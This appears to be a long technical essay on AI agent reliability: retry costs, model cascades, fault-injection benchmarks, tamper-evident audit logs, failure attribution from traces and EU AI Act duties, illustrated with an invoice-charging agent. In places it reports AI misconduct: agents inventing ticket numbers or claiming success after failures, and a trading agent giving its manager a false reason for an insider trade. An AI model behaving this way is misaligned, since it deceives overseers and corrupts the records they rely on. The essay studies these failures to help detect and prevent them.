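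Retries also raise the share of tasks that end in a silent failure, because each retry can produce a wrong result that goes undetected. For the cheaper model, the share rises from 5% of runs to 6.7% of tasks. The formula counts these tasks as finished. The cost per correct result is (*c* + *sL*) / (1 − *f* − *s*).

Human help can change the ranking. Suppose the harness allows two runs and then passes the task to a person at a cost of $10. The formula becomes (*c* + *sL*)(1 + *f*) + 10*f*². Even if silent failures cost nothing, the cheaper model now costs $0.69 per task and the stronger one $0.65. The cheaper model sends about 6% of tasks to a person, compared with 1% for the stronger one, and the added cost of human help outweighs its lower price.

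Checking for silent failures favors the cheaper model. Suppose a one-cent comparison with the payment ledger catches four out of five silent failures for both models. The loss per silent failure at which the two models cost the same then rises from $8.80 to about $41. This assumes the harness can retry immediately after catching a failure, but after a wrong charge it would have to refund the customer first.

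### When another attempt stops paying

The formula assumes that every retry has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. A persistent fault breaks this assumption. If the ticket service never works and the agent always reports the problem honestly, *f* is 1 and the formula divides by zero, as it should for a harness that retries forever.

Retries do more harm if the agent is sometimes dishonest. Suppose that in nine runs out of ten it reports that the ticket service is broken, and in the other it invents a ticket. After one run, finance has a 10% chance of receiving a false ticket number, but if the harness allows up to four runs, the chance is 34%. Without a limit, the harness would retry until the agent invented a ticket. A retry limit therefore reduces the risk of silent failures as well as wasted money.

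Retries also lose value when some tasks are harder than others. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) gives an example in which an agent solves half its tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. One attempt at each task solves half of them, so if an attempt costs *c*, each solved task costs 2*c*. But nine out of ten tasks that fail are hard ones, and a second attempt at those usually fails too. Retrying the failed tasks once raises the share solved to only 59% and the cost per solved task to about 2.5*c*. If every task had a 50% chance of being solved on each attempt, the retry would raise the share to 75% and the cost per solved task would stay at 2*c*.

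Huang then estimated the effect from recorded runs of the coding agent OpenHands, which had attempted 500 programming tasks four times each with GPT-5:

| Attempts allowed | Tasks solved | Cost of each additional solved task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7% | $0.70 |
| 2 | 66.1% | $3.02 |
| 3 | 68.5% | $6.96 |
| 4 | 70.0% | $10.14 |

With four attempts, the average cost per solved task is $1.32, but the last few solved tasks cost about $10 each. Another attempt makes financial sense only if a solved task is worth more to the operator than the figure in the last column. Across twelve other configurations of coding agents, four attempts typically raised the cost per solved task by 77%. On a customer-service benchmark, the increase was 24%.

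These estimates assume that a test reliably detects success and that every attempt starts from a clean copy of the files. A programming task can meet both conditions, but the invoice task may not, because the first attempt may have already charged the customer.

*ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) sets a maximum number of steps, tool calls and retries for each of its 6,800 simulated tasks, and too many retries end the run. It also reports *S*(*k*), the share of all tasks that an agent solves with at most *k* tool calls, for *k* = 4, 8, 16 and 32. A task solved only after 30 calls counts only at the limit of 32, so an agent can't hide poor recovery by retrying indefinitely.

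So far, Sigdel and Baral have tested only three scripted programs, not language models. All three solved 25% of the 1,000 public test tasks at every limit. They averaged only about three calls per task, so higher limits didn't help. Two of the programs could also repair a rejected request. This raised their recovery score for timeouts from 0% to 50% but left their success rate on those tasks at about 50%, so the recovery score alone doesn't show whether a program completes more tasks.

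### Starting with the cheaper model

Some operators use a cascade, which tries a cheaper model first and passes the task to a stronger one only if the cheaper one fails. *AgentRouter* (2026) compares several such methods on tasks with 4 to 12 steps. One cascade kept 96.8% of the quality of using GPT-4o throughout and cost 44.1% less. The models are old, and the quality score does not distinguish honest failures from silent ones.

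A cascade can respond only to failures it detects. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) studies agents that start with little reasoning and retry with the maximum amount, and its analysis assumes that an outside check reliably judges the first attempt. Without such a check, the invoice harness would escalate a task when the cheaper model reported a failure, but would accept the output when the model failed without reporting it.

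With the invented figures above, a cascade costs $0.24 per task if *L* is $1 and $6.52 if *L* is $120. Both amounts lie between the costs of the two models used alone, and no value of *L* makes the cascade the cheapest option. If all tasks are equally hard and attempts are independent, an honest failure doesn't change either model's chance of success on the next attempt, so the model that was the better choice at first still is.

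Cascades can save money when tasks vary in difficulty, because the cheaper model's failure then suggests that the task is hard. *SWE-Router* (2026), which studies programming tasks, notes that a task's description often doesn't reveal its difficulty, but the agent's first few steps do. The paper starts from the usual rule, which chooses the weaker model when *r*₁ − λ*c*₁ is greater than *r*₂ − λ*c*₂, where *r* is each model's estimated chance of success, *c* is its cost, and λ converts dollars into chances of success. For payments, the rule would need a term for damage, since it counts an honest failure and a duplicate charge as equally bad.

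When a stronger model takes over a task from a cheaper one, it needs a record of what the cheaper model has already done, just as a replacement agent in a team does. Without that record, it may charge the customer again. A substitution test for a cascade should therefore force the switch right after the charge.

### Whether better models will remove the problem

One might expect better models to make all this testing unnecessary. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

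1. Newer models complete more tasks when the tools work.
2. Models that complete more tasks also cope better with faults.
3. When the better models do fail, they rarely fail silently.
4. A good enough model can overcome any fault that matters.
5. Operators will be able to afford such models.

There is strong evidence that newer models generally do better, with exceptions. On Li and colleagues' business tasks, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs, compared with 32.1% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. But GPT-6 Astra succeeded in only 58.3%, compared with 65.4% for the older GPT-5.4. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, reached 60.8% after Li and colleagues gave it extra training on tasks of this kind. Someone choosing a model for invoices therefore can't rely on its age or size.

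Silent failures also seem to become rarer. Li and colleagues sorted failed runs by their main visible cause. One category covers agents that made a wrong change, such as updating the wrong record, sometimes while reporting success. Multiplying this category's share of failures by each model's failure rate gives about 22% of all runs for o3-pro, 3% for GPT-5.4, and less than 1% for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The rate for Qwen3.8-27B was 1% before the extra training, so a cheap model can also do well here. These figures understate silent failures, because a much larger category includes agents that continued as if a failed action had worked.

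### A larger model under the same faults

The evidence is mixed on whether better models handle faults better. In Limbo, the strongest models almost never duplicated an action when a lookup could show what had happened, while GPT-4.1 usually duplicated it. In ToolMaze, however, none of the nine models passed more than 9% of the tasks in which the right response was to stop.

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* tests the effect of model size directly. Its tool, MCP-Injector, injects a mix of faults based on real complaints. The researchers collected discussions of problems and code changes from 1,774 public MCP projects, and a language model classified 57,240 of these items. Most described no failure. Among the 13,824 used for the mix, 91% concerned permanent faults, 71% involved an explicit error message, and 19% involved wrong or malformed data without one. People seldom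 report a glitch that goes away by itself, so the researchers treat the mix as a stress test rather than an estimate of how often each fault occurs.

Two open models from the same family, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, then attempted 25 tasks. The numbers give their size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Each model attempted every task in three harnesses and under three conditions: no injector, an injector that changed nothing, and an injector with the fault mix. Each combination was repeated three times, for a total of 1,350 runs, which the paper calls cells.

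The faults reduced the average task score by 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of ten. Part of that drop was probably unavoidable, since no agent can get data from a tool that never works. The 120B model kept no larger a share of its fault-free score than the 20B model. It also finished fewer runs under faults (91.1% compared with 95.6%), though that difference could be due to chance.

The title's conclusion that scale "does not purchase fault tolerance" fits these two models, but the result is weak evidence about capability in general. Without faults, the models scored almost the same on these tasks (8.37 and 8.13), so the larger one had little extra ability to help it recover. It also faced more faults per run (4.6 compared with 3.9), and the uncertainty is wide enough that size could still have a modest benefit. Testing models that differ more in ability would give better evidence.

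Some runs also scored well without using the tools, as in Iannillo's restaurant-bill experiment. In one run with faults, the 120B model did a set of unit conversions from memory. The judge gave it 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task but only 1.2 for its use of tools.

The choice of harness may matter more than model size. Agents in LangChain's harness lost less of their score to faults than agents in the other two. This evidence is only suggestive, because agents in one of the other harnesses encountered almost four times as many faults per run, which may explain their lower scores.

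### Accuracy and reliability

Rabanser and colleagues take a broader view. They compare accuracy with reliability across 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026, using τ-bench's customer-service tasks and GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and file handling. They measure reliability with twelve metrics in four groups:

- Consistency covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of steps, take them in the same order, and consume similar resources.
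- Robustness covers how much accuracy survives tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- Predictability covers whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and is higher for tasks it gets right. A third metric combines the two.
- Safety covers how often the agent breaks a rule and how serious the worst violation is.

The overall score averages the first three groups. The researchers report safety separately, because a rare disaster could disappear in an average.

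Over the two years, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents became better at estimating how often they succeed, but not reliably better at identifying which tasks they had failed. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. On τ-bench, the most common rule violation was making incorrect charges and refunds, which is directly relevant to an agent that handles invoices.

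Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's website, reports the same pattern for the newest models it has tested, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. These models were clearly more accurate than their predecessors, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which the site does not yet cover.

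The link between capability and reliability may be stronger than this summary suggests. On the site's leaderboard, the six most reliable agents are also the six most accurate. The scoring also limits how far reliability can rise with accuracy. If an agent succeeds at a task with frequency *p*, its outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The score therefore falls from 1 to 0 when an agent improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time. The least accurate agent, at 16.7%, has the fifth-highest outcome consistency because it fails so regularly.

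The study also shows little about recovery from faults, because the automatic retries described earlier resolve most faults before the agent sees them. The three retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so only about 2% of calls reach the agent with a fault.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be consistent, but say no agent is close to perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. Until one is, two equally accurate agents can need very different handling. If an agent always fails on invoices in foreign currencies, the operator can send those to a person, but if it fails on different invoices each time, someone has to check them all.

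### Faults that no model can overcome

Some failures hardly depend on the model's ability. Double delivery caused duplicates in Limbo, and some of the products Khan tested repeated finished steps after a crash. A better model could attach an idempotency key more often, but it can't make a ticket service accept one. The argument depends most on the premise that a good enough model can overcome every important fault, and these failures show that the premise is false.

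### What falling prices change

Operators will probably be able to afford much better models, because the price of a given level of performance has been falling quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of the yearly decline that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance.

In the cost formula, lower prices reduce *c* but not *L*. If both invented models became ten times cheaper and failed as often as before, the stronger one would become the better choice once a silent failure cost more than 88 cents, instead of $8.80. Cheaper models weaken the case for accepting more silent failures to save on each run. They also do little to reduce the total cost where mistakes are expensive. With a loss of $120 per silent failure, the stronger model's cost per task would fall only from $1.89 to $1.39, because $1.33 of it comes from damage.

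## Records that show what an agent did

Part of the loss from a silent failure is the time staff spend working out what went wrong, and how long that takes depends on what the system recorded. Suppose the customer disputes the $120 charge three months later. Someone who never saw the run has to find out who asked for the charge, which component sent it, whether it was a retry, who approved it, and whether anyone could have altered the record since.

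### Logs, traces, explanations and evidence

A log is a list of events that a program recorded as they happened, such as "10:02, called payment tool". A trace links the events of one run, so a reader can see that the charge followed an approval and that the ticket includes the charge number. An explanation is the model's stated reasons for what it did. For an outsider, evidence is a record that the party being examined could not have invented or secretly changed.

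For the disputed charge, the harness and the payment service each hold part of the answer:

| Question | Trace kept by the harness | Records of the payment service |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it? | The first message and the account it came from | Only the company's account |
| Which component sent it? | The agent, a sub-agent or an automatic retry, if the harness labels its calls | The login details that came with the request |
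| Was it a retry? | Both requests, with any idempotency keys | The charges made, and perhaps a repeated key |
| Who approved it? | The approval, if the harness saved it | Nothing |
| Could someone have altered the record? | Yes, if the operator can edit the trace | Not the operator |

The trace can be used to answer more of the questions, but the payment service's records are harder to dispute. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that trade shares and other assets, ranks evidence as an auditor would. The agent's own explanation is at the bottom, and confirmation from an outside party, such as a broker, is at the top. In the survey's invented example, an agent believes it holds 3,000 shares while the broker's statement shows 2,800. Reading the agent's explanation more closely would not reveal the difference. An agent's report can also be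 wrong without being dishonest, as the unreported duplicates in Limbo showed.

Even an accurate trace does not show that an action was justified. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what influenced a decision from what supports it. If the billing database returns an incorrect amount of $210 and the agent charges it, the trace correctly links the database's reply to the charge, but the reply does not justify the charge.

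### Five dimensions of an auditable record

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, start from the verdict an auditor has to reach and work out what the record must contain. They arrive at five dimensions, each with at least one measure. The figures in the last column are invented:

| Dimension | Measure | Invoice task |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability: what happened? | Share of relevant actions that appear in the record | The run had an approval, a charge, a retry, a ticket and an email, and the record lacks the approval: 80% |
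| Lifecycle coverage: in what context? | Share of the run's phases that appear | The record covers two of four phases and omits the wait for approval and the restart after a crash: 50% |
| Policy checkability: did the agent follow the rules? | Share of rules that the record can settle | Three of four rules: 75% |
| Responsibility attribution: who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain from the component that acted back to the person who asked | Two of five actions: 40% |
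| Evidence integrity: can an auditor trust the record? | A scale from 0 (no protection) to 3 (signed) | Each entry is linked to the one before: level 2 |

A record can score well on one measure and still be useless. For example, an entry that reads only "called payment tool" counts as a recorded action, though it omits the amount and the customer. Nian and colleagues therefore add a second measure, record fidelity, which is the share of necessary fields that each entry contains.

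Gaps in the record are also ambiguous. If it shows no approval phase, perhaps nobody approved the charge or nobody recorded the approval. Writing a marker whenever a phase begins or ends would help, but Nian and colleagues regard this as an unsolved measurement problem. They also let each operator decide what scores are high enough.

### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

Suppose the company requires a manager to approve any charge above $100 before the agent sends it. Checking the $120 charge against this rule requires the amount, the approver, and the times of the approval and the request. Suppose also that the log format has no field for the approver.

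1. The record can settle the rule only if the relevant entries together contain every field the rule requires.
2. No entry contains the approver.
3. The result is therefore neither "complied" nor "violated" but "undecidable".

Ten thousand more entries in the same format would not change this. Nian and colleagues prove the general version, which they say is not a deep result. The converse doesn't hold, since an approver's name on Monday's charge doesn't show whether anyone approved Tuesday's. Some cases need fewer fields. For example, a $50 charge complies no matter who approved it.

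Nobody can add the field after a run, so a company that wants to enforce the approval rule has to include the field in its log format before the first run.

### Append-only, hash-chained and signed records

At level 0 of the integrity scale, anyone with access to the log can change it unnoticed. An append-only log (level 1) accepts new entries but does not let anyone delete or reorder old ones. An outsider still has to trust the software that enforces this.

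A hash chain (level 2) gives the outsider something to check. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character produces a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. Each entry in the chain includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. Real fingerprints are usually 64 characters long, but invented ones of four characters are enough to show the method:

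| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:01, manager approved $120 for invoice 1047 | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:02, payment service took $120, charge 8841 | 7c1e | b390 |
| 3 | 10:03, ticket service opened ticket 562 | b390 | 4f0a |

1. The logging program computes 7c1e from the text of entry 1.
2. It computes b390 from the text of entry 2 together with 7c1e, and 4f0a from the text of entry 3 together with b390.
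3. Later, someone changes the approved amount in entry 1 to $210. The fingerprint of entry 1 becomes d25b, but entry 2 still contains 7c1e, so the mismatch is visible.
4. A more careful forger also recomputes entries 2 and 3. The chain is consistent again, but it no longer ends in 4f0a. An auditor who noted 4f0a at the time will detect the change.
5. With a signed record (level 3), the logging program also signs the final fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but a forger without the secret key cannot sign the new ending.

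An operator who holds both the log and the secret key can rebuild the chain and sign it again. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, acknowledges a similar limit in PunkGo, a program that logs agents' actions on a personal computer. Someone with full control of the computer can stop PunkGo, edit the stored log and rebuild it. Zhang proposes using protected hardware and keeping fingerprints somewhere else.

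PunkGo arranges its fingerprints in a tree instead of a chain. It combines them in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one fingerprint is left for the whole log. Proving that an entry belongs to a log of 10,000 entries takes 14 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes. A company could use this proof to show a customer that the entry for their charge is in the log without disclosing anyone else's.

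None of these methods can prove that a record is complete. If the agent sent the email to finance through a connection that the harness does not log, the three entries above still pass every check. Numbering the entries reveals a deletion from the middle, but not an event that was never logged. Deleting entry 3 leaves a valid chain of two, so nobody will notice unless they know there was a third. The chain also does not prove that an entry was true when the program wrote it. If the operator signs an unprotected log on Friday, the signature cannot reveal changes made before Friday.

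### Receipts from the services

An independent party can supply some of what the operator's log lacks. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that the service receiving a call sign a receipt for it. After taking the $120, the payment service would record the time, the result and fingerprints of the request and reply. It would encrypt this record so that only the agent's owner could read it, sign it with its own key and publish it in a public log. Neither the agent nor its operator could forge the receipt without the service's key.

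Each receipt is 467 bytes, and creating one took about 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop, excluding the time to send it to a public log. Persuading services to take part is harder. Figuera writes that none had adopted the protocol as of May 2026.

Receipts cannot show who approved the charge, because the payment service never had that information. The public log could also return ten valid receipts and withhold ten others, and the owner could not tell from the ten that any were missing. The method also depends on the service being independent, because a company that runs its own ticket server would be signing its own receipts.

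### Evidence on current systems

Nian and colleagues argue that most agent systems are far from auditable. They scanned the code of six open-source projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent, and found 617 security problems. In 64% of these, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. They reason that insecure tools cannot produce trustworthy records.

That is indirect evidence, since a tool can have a security flaw and still log every call. Some of the 617 may also be false alarms, since only 134 were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When Nian and colleagues ran a later version of the scanner on another project, OpenClaw, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false.

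The evidence that good records add little delay is stronger. Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against a set of rules, holds it for a person to review if necessary, and writes a signed, hash-chained log entry. Over 1,000 calls, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so the added delay is not a good reason to go without such records.

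Blocking calls can also stop harmless ones. Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, 10,000 invoices with three calls each would produce about 360 false alarms. Aegis also records which agent made a call but not the full chain back to the person who asked for it, so its records may not be enough to answer the first question about the $120 charge. Nian and colleagues developed all the tools they tested, and they have not yet fully audited a working system.

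If logs are lost, a hidden statistical pattern that each agent in a team leaves in its text can help show which agent wrote what. Reading the pattern requires the right key. In tests, this method identified the correct agent for 82% to 87% of the tokens. The pattern exists only in text, so it might show which agent wrote an email to finance but not which one charged a card.

### What benchmarks cover and omit

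Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on execution provenance, the record of how an agent's inputs, steps and outputs depend on one another. Of the 25 benchmark entries in their catalog, 16 get the top rating for making traces available and four get it for labeling which evidence supports which claim, but none gets it for both. The four with top-rated labels mostly test whether a written answer agrees with its sources, and they involve no tool calls. Tool-use benchmarks, such as τ-bench, release traces and tool calls but no labels linking claims to evidence.

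No benchmark in the catalog covers the whole path from evidence and tool replies, through the agent's memory and intermediate claims, to the final answer, changes in outside services and any repairs. None scores whether a record helps anyone repair a failed run. Wang and colleagues chose and rated the works without an independent second rater, so they may have missed some works.

Researchers have no agreed measure of how complete a trace is. An observer who has only the trace cannot count what it leaves out. Wang and colleagues suggest running the agent in a harness that records everything and scoring the ordinary trace against the full record. Measuring whether a trace shows the correct dependencies is harder, because experts can reasonably disagree about, for example, whether the approval or the original plan triggered the charge.

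### Finding the step that caused a failure

*ReCast* (2026) defines the root cause of a failed run as the earliest decisive error. To test whether an error is decisive, one replaces the action with a correct one, keeps everything before it the same and reruns the rest. The error is decisive if the run then succeeds. If the invoice agent selects the wrong one of two customers with similar names and charges that customer a few steps later, the root cause is the selection. Choosing the right customer at that step would make the run succeed, and the later charge only carries out the earlier mistake.

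Models that read traces often blame the step where the trouble becomes visible. In an example from *AgentTrace* (2026), one agent makes a typing error in a program, a second approves the code, and a third runs it and gets an error message. The model blamed the last step. Blaming the first error is no safer. *AgentRx* (2026) describes an agent that failed to open some documents but later recovered, so a label blaming the early failure was wrong.

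*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested how much the answer depends on what the trace contains. In its simulated office workflows, a fault makes one step select a valid reference to the wrong record. Several steps later, the system updates that record without raising an error, and a final check finds the mismatch. Five models read 216 traces with such faults and 96 without.

With full traces, all five models detected nearly every failure, and four of them usually found the step where it began. Zhu and Pu then reduced the same traces to the fields that have a direct counterpart in OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for monitoring software. The models still scored at least 99.5% on a detection measure that combines missed faults and false alarms, but they found the right step in at most 0.5% of cases. They nearly always chose the step at which the agent updated the wrong record. Developers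 could presumably do better by adding fields to the standard ones.

The most important content was the decision, meaning which reference the step had selected. Without it, no model found the right step in any run. Removing the details of tool inputs and results left accuracy at 81% or higher and improved it for some models.

Zhu and Pu also built pairs of traces that looked identical but had faults at different steps. The correct response was that the record could not settle the question:

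| Model | Found the right step with the full trace | Named a step when the record could not settle it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 44.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.2% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.3% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.7% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 33.8% | 100% |

A prompt telling the models to first rule out other explanations reduced these unsupported answers for the first three models, but not for the other two.

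The high scores in the middle column come from one artificial kind of fault. On traces of natural failures in three public agent systems, the same five models found the decisive step only 9.6% to 24.3% of the time, though Zhu and Pu had shortened long requests in those traces. Scores for finding the step are similarly low on Who&When, an older collection of failed multi-agent runs. Ren and colleagues cite a best result of 14.2% for finding the step and 53.5% for finding the responsible agent. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reached 25.4% for the exact step on part of the collection, no better than a simpler method that reads the trace one step at a time.

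*AgenTracer* (2025) trained a small model on labeled examples produced by injecting faults into successful runs and replaying failed ones with corrections. The model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on Who&When by up to 18%.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that no model, however well it reads, can tell from a finished transcript whether something caused a failure or merely occurred alongside it. The paper proposes restoring the saved state, changing only the suspected cause and letting the same agent continue. One rerun is not enough, because a model may decide differently on identical inputs. Ren and colleagues cite tests in which leading models repeated their decision only 50% to 96% of the time. The tester therefore needs several reruns with the change and several without it.

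### A traceability test

Trace logs have helped users recover their own failed runs, but a record for outsiders should also work for someone who knows nothing about the run. A tester can measure this with the invoice task:

1. Run the task in a harness that records everything, and save the services' own records as the answer key.
2. Crash the harness after the payment service takes the $120 but before the reply is saved. Then let the run resume and repeat the charge with the same idempotency key.
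3. Give only the system's ordinary record to a reader who did not see the run and does not know about the crash.
4. Ask the reader a fixed list of questions, and allow "not in the record" as an answer.
5. Count the correct, wrong and unanswered questions.

Suppose the ordinary record leaves out idempotency keys. The result might look like this:

| Question | Answer key | Reader's answer | Score |
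|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked for the charge? | A clerk in finance | A clerk in finance | Correct |
| Who approved it? | A manager, at 10:01 | A manager, at 10:01 | Correct |
| What sent the second request? | The resumed run | The resumed run | Correct |
| Did it have the same key as the first? | Yes | Not in the record | Unanswered |
| How many times did the customer pay? | Once | Twice | Wrong |
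| What was unfinished at the crash? | The ticket and the email | The ticket and the email | Correct |

The reader reconstructed four of the six facts, got one wrong and left one unanswered. The wrong answer is worse, because someone who believes the customer paid twice might refund $120 that the customer owed. The tester should report wrong and unanswered questions separately, because a single percentage would not distinguish them. The developer can also use the result to decide what to fix, since recording the key would probably have prevented both mistakes.

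The test needs controls. A second reader gets only the agent's final report, so the tester can see how much the record adds. A third gets the record of an uninterrupted run, to check whether readers invent problems because they expect to find some. The tester can also alter one entry in the record to see whether a reader notices.

Ren and colleagues propose a similar exercise for trading agents, in which a reviewer has to find an injected fault and every decision it affected without flagging unaffected ones. Their minimum record for a single trade has five elements: time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, the link from the order to its purpose, the model's version and settings, and any human involvement. The most complete record in the studies they reviewed had three of the five.

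### The costs of recording everything

A full trace of the invoice task contains the customer's name, payment details and perhaps a password that a tool returned by mistake. Deleting such data later conflicts with tamper protection, because removing a name from entry 2 would break the chain. The harness can instead keep personal details in a separate store and put only their fingerprint in the chain. It should add a long random number to the details before computing the fingerprint, or anyone could recover a short value such as "$120" by trying every likely amount. After the company deletes the details and the random number, the chain remains valid, but nobody can use it to prove what the entry contained. If the law sets a minimum retention period, the company can't delete them until that period ends.

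Records of short tasks take little storage, but records of long ones can grow quickly because the harness resends the whole conversation to the model at every step. If each of 50 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the final conversation is 50,000 tokens long, but saving the full prompt at every step would store 1,275,000 tokens, about 25 times as much. Saving each new message once avoids most of this duplication, as long as the harness also records whenever it shortens or rewrites the conversation.

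The agent's stated reasoning is the easiest part of the record to read but the riskiest to rely on. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which a trading agent gave its manager a false reason for an insider trade. In another, models' explanations misidentified the inputs that had driven their answers.

The reasoning is still worth keeping because it suggests what to test. If the invoice agent writes that it charged $120 because the invoice showed that amount, the tester can restore the run in a sandbox, change the invoice to $130 and let the agent continue several times. If the agent still charges $120 every time, the amount must have come from somewhere else.

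## Standards and laws on agent records and testing

Whether a company has to keep such records or run such tests depends on the kind of document that sets out the practice. A binding law applies whether or not the company agrees to it, and authorities can fine violators. A formal standard is a technical specification that a standards body drafts and its members vote on. Following it is optional unless a law or contract requires it. A voluntary framework is organized advice, often from a government agency. A technical convention settles small matters, such as what to call the field that holds a tool's name, so that one company's software can read another's traces.

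The main binding law here is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages.

### Which agents the AI Act covers

The EU AI Act's rules on logs, human oversight and robustness apply only to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses of AI, and Annex I lists safety laws for products that may contain high-risk AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as scoring exams, sorting job applications, deciding who gets a loan, and robot-assisted surgery.

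Charging customers for invoices does not resemble any of these examples, so the rules would probably not apply to the invoice agent. They could apply if the agent also decided which customers could pay in instalments, because it might then be assessing their creditworthiness.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of these rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. It attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national bodies that will check compliance. Papers written before July 2026 often give the outdated start date of 2 August 2026, as do some copies of the law, such as the Future of Life Institute's older page for Article 19.

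Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. A lending agent that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore run for years without meeting the logging rule. The provision does not specify whether replacing the agent's model with a cheaper one counts as a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

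Annex I systems may also face fewer duties than under the original Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amendments, the Commission may limit the duties where product law already gives equal protection. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. Lawmakers also moved machinery to a group of products to which the articles on logging and oversight do not directly apply.

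The amending regulation mentions "Agentic AI" in a list of codes that describe which technologies an assessment body is qualified to examine. The entry creates no duties for agents.

### What the articles require

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Six articles matter most for failure tests and records:

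| Article | Who must act | Main requirement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider | Test the system before sale against measures and thresholds set in advance | Which measures, and which faults |
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log relevant events automatically | The contents of the log, for most systems |
| 14 | Provider | Let people monitor, override and stop the system | How quickly it must stop |
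| 15 | Provider | Make the system accurate, robust and secure | How much robustness is enough |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Protection against tampering |
| 26 | Deployer | Appoint competent overseers, suspend a system that may present a risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Protection against tampering |

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page gives the current text on logging, which requires a system's log to cover events that help people identify risks, follow the system's performance after sale and monitor its operation. The article sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For a lending agent, the article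 does not require the log to name the person who approved a decision. The approval rule in the invoice example was undecidable because that same field was missing.

If the invoice agent were high-risk, the six-month minimum would cover the customer who disputes a charge after three months, but by eight months the company might have lawfully deleted the log. However, the period must also suit the system's purpose, so a company whose customers have a year to dispute a charge would struggle to justify keeping logs for only six months. Other laws, especially on personal data, can change the period. The duty covers only logs under the company's control, and an agent's records may be spread among a harness vendor, a model provider and several services.

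Neither retention article mentions hash chains, signatures or any other protection against tampering, so a text file that the operator can edit might satisfy both.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page states that overseers must be able to interrupt a system so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state". The article does not define a safe state or set a time limit. The requirement is easier to apply to a machine whose motor can simply stop than to an agent that has charged a customer but not yet told finance, because what the stopped run leaves behind may need attention. The article also requires that overseers can "reverse" the system's output, where this is appropriate and proportionate. A refund could count as reversing a charge, but there is no equivalent for a sent email.

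Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer that has reason to think a system may present a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. The deployer therefore needs a way to stop every running copy of an agent and prevent scheduled runs from starting.

### Whether the Act requires recovery tests

None of these articles mentions fault injection. Read together, though, they come close to requiring some test of how a system handles faults:

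1. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to faults within the system or its environment, particularly those that arise from contact with people or other systems. A payment service that loses a reply fits this description.
2. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires testing to ensure that a system meets the requirements in the same part of the Act, which include resilience to faults.
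3. Article 9 also requires testing before sale, against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined in advance.
4. A provider therefore has to test resilience to faults in some way, and it cannot choose the passing score after seeing the results.

No court has yet confirmed this reading of the text. If it is right, fault injection would be an obvious way to comply. A provider could define the measure as the share of silent failures when the ticket service confirms a ticket that it never saved, and set the threshold at 1%. Article 13 supports this reading because it requires providers to state, in their instructions for deployers, the level of robustness against which they tested the system.

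A provider could also comply with much weaker tests, such as ones that inject only timeouts, which current agents handle well, and leave out shortened data and lost replies. Article 15 does not require backups or fail-safe plans either, saying only that robustness "may" come from them, and it gives no unit for measuring "as resilient as possible". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in these provisions and notes that earlier research had paid them little attention. The Act directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring robustness, which suggests that the law needs them.

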